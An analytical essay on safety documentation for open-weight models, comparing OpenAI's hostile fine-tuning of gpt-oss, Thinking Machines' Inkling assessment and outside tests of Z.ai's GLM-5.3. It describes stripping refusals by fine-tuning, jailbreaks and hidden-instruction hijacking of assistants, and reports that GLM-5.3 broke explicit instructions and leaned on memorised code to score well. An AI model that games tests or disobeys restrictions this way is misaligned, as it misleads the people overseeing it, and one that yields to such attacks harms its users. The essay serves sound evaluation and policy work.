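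A developer of a powerful model has good reason not to publish a version trained on unfiltered data. It could instead disclose the subject it filtered, the share of data it removed, when in training it did so, and the scores before and after filtering and after fine-tuning attacks. Vetted auditors could examine the word list, the classifier and a sample of the removed documents in confidence. The public summary would reveal little, because anyone with the weights can find the gap in the model's knowledge by questioning it.

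## Worst-case testing before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

The Deep Ignorance models are too small to interest a serious attacker. OpenAI ran the same kind of test on a much more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing its weights on 5 August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, compared the result with other models, and published much of what it found. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reported a similar assessment of its open-weight model Inkling.

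OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two text-only models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller runs in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy, the combination that Chae and colleagues consider contradictory. The company calls the document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems around the models and choose their own safeguards.

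### The model an attacker will hold

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated potential harm by testing how often their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion study to the card, argues that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can alter.

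Refusals also hide a model's capabilities. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of dangerous biology, whether or not it could answer correctly. The difference doesn't matter much to a company that runs the model unchanged, but it determines what an attacker gains by removing the refusals.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

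The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for giving the desired kind of answer. In the first stage, the team rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on general tests.

The team then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version with a web browser and specialist data, including exercises on its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

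OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It had judged o3, another closed model, to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests as one comparison.

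They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers new abilities. They did not fine-tune these models for harm, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with them and therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss would add.

### Good at answering, poor at troubleshooting

The biology version did well on written questions but less well at working out why an experiment had failed.

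| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating biological threats | about 20% | above | below | about equal |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
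| ProtocolQA, errors in published lab procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, altered versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

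Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a less sophisticated attacker could probably get much of the same result without the specialist data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the original training, but this filtering, which was milder than that in Deep Ignorance, had no clear effect on the scores.

Training the model for hacking achieved little. The altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.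 An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but repeated failures on a live system would attract attention.

These hacking results are now mainly of historical interest, because open-weight models have since become much better at simulated attacks. They also don't establish an upper limit for gpt-oss, since "worst case" here means the worst that a well-equipped team managed before release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were basic, and that restoring the filtered documents might have increased the model's abilities further. Someone may also find a better attack later, as Rosati and colleagues did with the Deep Ignorance models.

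Tech Policy Press criticised the study's focus as narrow. For many other harms, including hate, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, the card reports only how the released model behaves.

### One model, two scores

The long-form biology questions show most clearly why a refusal score needs a capability score beside it.

| | gpt-oss-120b as released | gpt-oss-120b after hostile fine-tuning |
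|---|---|---|
| Response to unsafe requests | No unsafe content in 98–99% of answers to known jailbreaks | Refuses almost nothing |
| Long-form biological-threat questions | 0.0, because it refuses | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |

A downstream developer who puts the unchanged model into a study aid can learn from the first column that the model resists familiar tricks. But the card reports that in OpenAI's harder test, based on realistic conversations, the model gave safe answers only 69% of the time on non-violent illicit activity. It was also worse than OpenAI's closed o4-mini at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, so the developer may need other safeguards.

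A regulator or a biosecurity team needs the second column because the score after fine-tuning shows that the model already had knowledge that could help someone plan an attack. The 0.0 alone suggests that it had none. The score after fine-tuning doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because the same model is still worse than experts at troubleshooting lab work.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and a modified one. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and found that larger models had larger gaps. A refusal score is therefore most misleading for the largest models, which matter most. The gap also depends on the subject being tested. The released gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests, so its ordinary score was already close to what OpenAI's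 attack could achieve.

### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to criticise its method. The reviewers received a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, and explains in the card why it rejected the other three urgent ones.

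| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Added training on faulty procedures and created TroubleshootingBench |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results with only the refusals removed |
| State the assumed attacker's skill, data and computing budget | Added this to the study |
| Let the model make several attempts and choose the best, in all tests | Declined, after partial trials suggested little gain |
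| Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | Declined, because no other test gave the same signal |
| Combine open and closed models, to see whether open ones fill the gaps left by refusals | Declined, because closed models rarely refused on these mostly harmless tests |

The reviewers improved the study. TroubleshootingBench, for example, uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own lab work and that are not online, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

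The decision to keep ProtocolQA is harder to judge. METR (2025) explains that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI presents keeping the test as the cautious choice, but if a model must pass ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping a test that every model fails makes the High label harder to reach. Outsiders can't tell how much the test counted, because OpenAI has not published its rule for classifying a model as High.

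METR made an urgent request for clear criteria for High, which it judged only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk that it had registered in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

METR's review was also limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. Before making its recommendations, METR saw transcripts from an altered o4-mini but not from an altered gpt-oss. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and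 the published one. The account appeared in October, 11 weeks after OpenAI released the weights.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company aimed more to attract customers who want to adapt a model than to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks.

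The fullest account of the safety work, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), appeared 16 days later. It covers Inkling and a lighter model, Inkling-Small. Since neither was among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle several media, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible because two models with the same test score can differ greatly in how easy they are for an attacker to use.

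The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, a wide range of other misuse, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Thinking Machines describes the results as in line with those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide and eating disorders.
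- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The third part of the assessment was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Thinking Machines concluded from all three parts that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

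The model card, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, usefully warns downstream developers that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when users present them as role-play or ask indirectly, and the company recommends adding filters. This warning is more specific than those Chae and colleagues found in many cards. But the card doesn't name the models that produced the synthetic training data it mentions. Axios reports that the final phase of training used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

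### What readers can check

Both companies tested versions of their models without working refusals, but their model cards give readers very different amounts of information about the results.

| Information in the model card | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's assumed resources | Skills, data and computing described in general terms | None given |
| Scores with refusals removed | Given for biology and hacking | None given |
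| Open models used to judge added biological risk | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 | "the open-weight ecosystem" |
| Level that counts as too dangerous | "High", with expert baselines but no rule for combining them | "Material uplift", without a definition |
| Outside reviewers | Named, with a list of urgent advice that OpenAI declined | Mentioned but not named |

The safety scores that Thinking Machines does publish in the card measure the model as released. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to known jailbreaks, all nine models in its comparison score between 98.0% and 99.8%, too close together for readers to tell a cautious model from a risky one. FORTRESS, another test with hostile prompts, separates the models better. Inkling scores 78.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0% and the closed Claude Fable 5 96.0%. These scores could help a company choose a model for its product, but they don't help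 anyone predict what Inkling can do after hostile fine-tuning.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its study exactly either. OpenAI kept the altered weights private, used internal training software, and did not publish some of the test questions. It had good reasons to withhold the weights and questions, because attackers could use the altered weights directly and published questions soon end up in training data. It also described the attack only in general terms, which should be of little use to anyone planning one.

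The card and the study differ on some points, partly because the study used a near-final version of the model. For example, the card ranks o3 first on the multiple-choice biology test, but the study puts the altered gpt-oss one point ahead. The card describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, while the study describes it as the 80th-percentile score. These differences don't overturn the conclusion, but readers can spot them only because OpenAI published so much.

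Outsiders can also run worst-case tests. Dombrowski and colleagues released their toolkit so that others could measure the safety gap. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point benchmarked 27 models, including two with their guardrails deliberately removed, alongside the standard versions. However, independent testers generally start after the release, when their results can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

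A useful documentation standard would therefore require developers to finish worst-case tests before they release the weights. The model card would describe the attack in general terms and give its budget, the scores before and after it, the models used for comparison, and the score at which the developer would have held the model back. Developers could share the recipe and the most sensitive questions only with vetted reviewers. The card would give regulators and defenders information they could act on. Attackers could ignore it, but they would still be constrained by a developer's decision to filter the training data or delay the release.

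A fair objection to this standard is that few small developers have a million dollars to attack their own model. They could run the cheaper first stage, which only removes refusals but already reveals much of the hidden ability. Developers of derivative models may not need a full study either. When OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that classify content, it added no biology or cybersecurity data and applied the earlier worst-case results to the new models. This seems reasonable for a small change if the developer explains its reasoning so that others can question it.

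### The ratchet

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on a comparison with existing open models, and OpenAI used the same comparison as one of its two main tests. When many developers use this method, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can end in a very dangerous model.

Suppose developers will release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. If a dangerous model would score 30 points above today's best, ten releases could reach that level, even though each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

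The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the altered version of gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance on the best open models. Its marginal risk fell only because other companies had released stronger models.

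A year later the baseline was much higher. The two model cards share some tests of general ability:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Best other open model in Inkling's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 46.0% | 54.7% (GLM 5.2) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 80.1% | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) |

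The companies may have run the tests differently, and none of the tests measures the ability to cause harm. Still, a developer who promised in July 2026 to add nothing beyond what existing open models already offered could release a far more capable model than one who made the same promise a year earlier.

Defenders of open release argue, with good reason, that withholding a model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally capable one, while depriving researchers and businesses of a model they could have used. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, anyone wanting help with biology could still have removed the refusals from Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. A developer worried about the ratchet can't lower the baseline by withholding its own model.

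I find no way around this reply for a single release between close equals, but few models are equal in every way.

The altered gpt-oss clearly outscored the open models it was compared with on TroubleshootingBench. It also fits on one chip, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk only by test scores, and that how easy a model is to run or fine-tune could also matter.

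The reply also takes everyone else's releases as given. Each developer can justify its own release by pointing to the others, and the baseline still rises. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend judging absolute risk as well, so that a model above a fixed level of risk stays closed even if it adds little to the risk from existing models. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a limit, but outsiders can't confirm that it stays fixed while the criteria are secret. Thinking Machines agrees that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient" grounds for release.

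A fixed limit works only while every capable developer respects it. Once one of them releases a model above the limit, the others can again argue that holding back achieves little.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also widen access gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing smaller versions first and the full model about nine months later. *Beyond the Binary* likewise argues that release is not a simple choice between open and closed.

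Thinking Machines proposes to start with options such as monitored access through its own service, fine-tuning on its servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky to release today might become safe enough once defenders have patched their systems.

The company acknowledges a tension in the plan. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. The stages also have to be short, or defenders will be preparing for an outdated model. If a competitor releases an equally capable model before the stages finish, the remaining ones lose most of their value.

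Inkling was hardly a test of this approach. Outside testers had early access, but Axios reported at launch that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that customers could fine-tune the model on Thinking Machines' own service. Inkling-Small came closer, because the company previewed it that day, promised the weights after testing, and released them by the end of the month. The stages would matter more for the more powerful models the company is already training. Outsiders could influence the release decision for those models if the company published the results of each stage before moving to the next.

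## A powerful release tested by outsiders: GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in two stages in August 2026. Selected security partners could use it first, and about two weeks later anyone could download the weights. Although the model is unusually good at hacking, its model card includes no results from the safety evaluation that Z.ai promised to run between the two stages, and most of the public evidence about its risks comes from outsiders.

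### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the permanent controls at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

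Z.ai presented the release as an "open shield" that would help defenders against attackers. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), Z.ai had worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop an attacker. Two weeks is also a short head start, since security researchers have commonly given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

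Z.ai had released the weights by its deadline of 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, dates the release to 25 August, although that may only be the day Z.ai created the download page. Hugging Face's data for *GLM-5.3* show that nobody had to apply for access. Noze counted 94,403 downloads of the full model by 2 September, and Hugging Face's figure later reached 442,064.

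The journalists Baptista and Chen had reported in August that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can enforce such a rule only on its own servers. According to Axios, the company acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after its release.

### What Z.ai documented

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, is informative about what the model can do. It compares the model with seven others on 16 benchmarks, three of them about hacking. Two of the three measure how well a model builds exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw, for example to take over a computer.

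| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, exploit tasks completed out of 869, longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding flaws. It is still well behind them at exploiting flaws, though far ahead of GLM-5.2.

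The card's footnotes explain the test settings in detail, including the software around the model, the time limits and the websites it could reach. Noze praises this because it lets others repeat or challenge the results. The footnotes also explain that Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for each model's text generation speed, which readers could otherwise mistake for ordinary hours. Z.ai lists only three models that it ran on ExploitGym itself, and they don't include either of the closed models in the table above.

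Z.ai is less clear about where the hacking ability came from. The card describes it as "emergent" and as having "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Both accounts may be true if Z.ai wanted an improvement and got a larger one than it planned. Someone who reads only the card could easily conclude that the ability was accidental.

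The card and licence leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the risk of misuse.

| Topic | What Z.ai discloses in the card or licence |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Scores on three benchmarks, with test settings |
| Ancestry | Same base model as GLM-5.2, with different later training |
| Safety evaluation during the delay | No method and no results |
| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | No results |
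| Abilities after hostile fine-tuning | No results |
| Intended and forbidden uses | None listed |
| Control after release | No mention in the card |

As with gpt-oss, the lack of worst-case results matters less for hacking than for biology. Outside testers found that the released GLM-5.3 rarely refuses hacking tasks, but refusals could hide much of its ability in biology.

According to noze, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A business that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The revenue threshold means the condition applies almost only to giant cloud companies, which can already filter requests and ban customers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, has a plain MIT licence.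 By 2 September, people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model.

The newsletter Interconnects AI describes the new licence as part of a trend among leading Chinese developers. Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or fine-tuning of it, and MiniMax forbids some uses of its M3 model. Z.ai's security review is more relevant to safety than these terms, but an attacker who runs the model privately will never undergo it.

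### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it published no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the model in all three areas. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers.

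ExploitBench scores a model on how powerful an exploit it can build from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Z.ai later published similar figures for two of these models, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 40.0% for Opus 4.8. This agreement makes Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 more believable, even though the two organisations set up the test differently.

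CAISI did not confirm everything Z.ai had claimed. The company placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that could not have leaked into the training data.

The safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that required developing exploits step by step. Refusal rates on single requests can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent (a program that works through a task on its own). GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, although less often than other Chinese models.

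CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. Users can remove these refusals, as CAISI (2026) notes in its 17 July summary, so the results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Other results gave companies that wanted to build on GLM-5.2 useful information they could not have learned from Z.ai. Attackers can hijack an AI assistant by hiding instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood more attacks from an automated search than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

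### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were about 12% and 14%, too close to show which is better.

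Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells its closed models partly on the control it keeps over them, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open weights as dangerous. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the substantial commercial interests in this dispute, in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is calling for more open American models. However, the exploit result is poor advertising for Anthropic, because a free model performed almost as well as one the company had considered too dangerous for general release.

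The safeguard comparison needs more caution because the gap between the two companies' results partly reflects the difference between a monitored service, with filters and account bans, and a downloadable file. Stronger refusals might have deterred casual users, but they would not have lasted. jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, reports that copies of GLM-5.3-Flash with the refusals removed were online within about a week of its release. In a Hugging Face discussion, one user complained that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2, and another replied that this was "not an issue at all" for open-weight models.

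Irregular, a company that researches AI security, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. It refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Completing a scenario once is a low bar, but an attacker who can restart the model after a failure may need only one success. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

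Irregular also found a problem that affects the model card. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's training data included some of the original code, and code it reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

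A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw more easily. Memory could also inflate GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym, which also uses known flaws, so its 84.5% may overstate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar code. Z.ai blocked most websites during that test to prevent cheating, but the model could still use what it remembered. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

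The exploitation scores have better support. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which agrees with Z.ai's claim.

### The lag behind closed models

Several of these tests also help estimate how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes freely downloadable. In July, Britain's AISI measured this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

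AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a security expert with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks. In one of these, called The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

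The following table combines AISI's results with those of CAISI and Anthropic. The lag for GLM-5.3 runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | about 4 months |
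| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | under 5 months |

AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would catch up with the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up on Anthropic's exploit test. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, a lag of about six months.

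AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-defended company. But AISI didn't adapt its tools to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

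Because open models trail closed ones by a short and fairly steady lag, documentation of closed models is useful to people who worry about open ones. If a closed developer publishes detailed results from hacking tests in the spring, defenders can roughly forecast what anyone may be able to download by autumn. The forecast depends on the quality of the published tests, which is a reason to ask closed developers for capability results as well as refusal rates.

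### Testing without permission

Outside testers did not need Z.ai's consent to study the released weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two software firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated GLM-5.2's security skills by 25 June, nine days after its release. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Such a demonstration is more concrete than a benchmark score.

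Closed models are harder to test this way. CAISI measured the hacking ability of versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so CAISI depended on the companies for access. With GLM-5.2, it could download the weights. Similarly, METR could review OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before the model's release only under a nondisclosure agreement.

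Far fewer people can test GLM-5.3 than can download it, because the full model has 753 billion parameters. Even at reduced precision, CAISI needed servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips to run GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Smaller groups can rent access from a hosting service, but then they test whatever version the service runs.

Outside testing also cannot supply some of the information Z.ai left out. Nobody outside the company and its partners can tell what the two-week evaluation covered, whether it led to any changes, or what result would have stopped the release. Outsiders test what interests them, and the published tests of GLM-5.3 described above concentrate on hacking, so they don't make up for the missing results on biology.

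The most serious limitation is that the outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI's came about three weeks later, Anthropic's after a month and Irregular's after two months. If Z.ai had given the same testers access during the delay before release and published their results, the findings could have influenced its decision.

### Who could act on the results

By the time the results appeared, nobody could withdraw the model. People had downloaded the full version tens of thousands of times by 2 September, and others had uploaded compressed copies.

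AISI concluded that defenders have a short window to prepare, and cited advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Anthropic had given defenders a longer head start with Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became freely available.

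GLM-5.2 has already proved useful for defense. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used it to help contain an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. According to Axios, Hugging Face turned to the model after guardrails had prevented leading American models from helping. Guardrails that cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder hinder defenders, and an open model gave Hugging Face a way around them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated. One successful investigation can't settle the question, because defenders still have to install every fix while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

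Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke explicit instructions to reach correct answers. It advises companies that deploy the model to test whether it respects restrictions before they give it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 never refused during exploit development, so Z.ai had an opportunity to respond before it released GLM-5.3. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the attack scenarios Irregular tested either. If Z.ai tried to fix this during the delay, the effort had little visible effect on such tasks. The company has since helped write a risk framework for open-weight models.

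Governments can use the results to decide whether to restrict the next release or prepare for it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. According to a Lawfare commentary, keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should focus on securing their own and private systems. That advice is sound for models already online but less convincing for future ones, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws.

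### Has anyone used GLM-5.3 in a severe attack?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, made the best-known case against the warnings. In early October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little sign of new harm. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a severe attack to the model by then. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected security incidents to increase, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break.

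Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument later that month, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. He concedes that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and that some people in AI safety had described the danger reasonably. He adds that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

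A news search in early December 2026 found no severe attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. There have been plenty of severe incidents. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies, all within a few weeks. But a breach does not show which model the attackers used, if any. The rise in vulnerability disclosures is just as ambiguous, because defenders using AI to search for flaws would also cause it.

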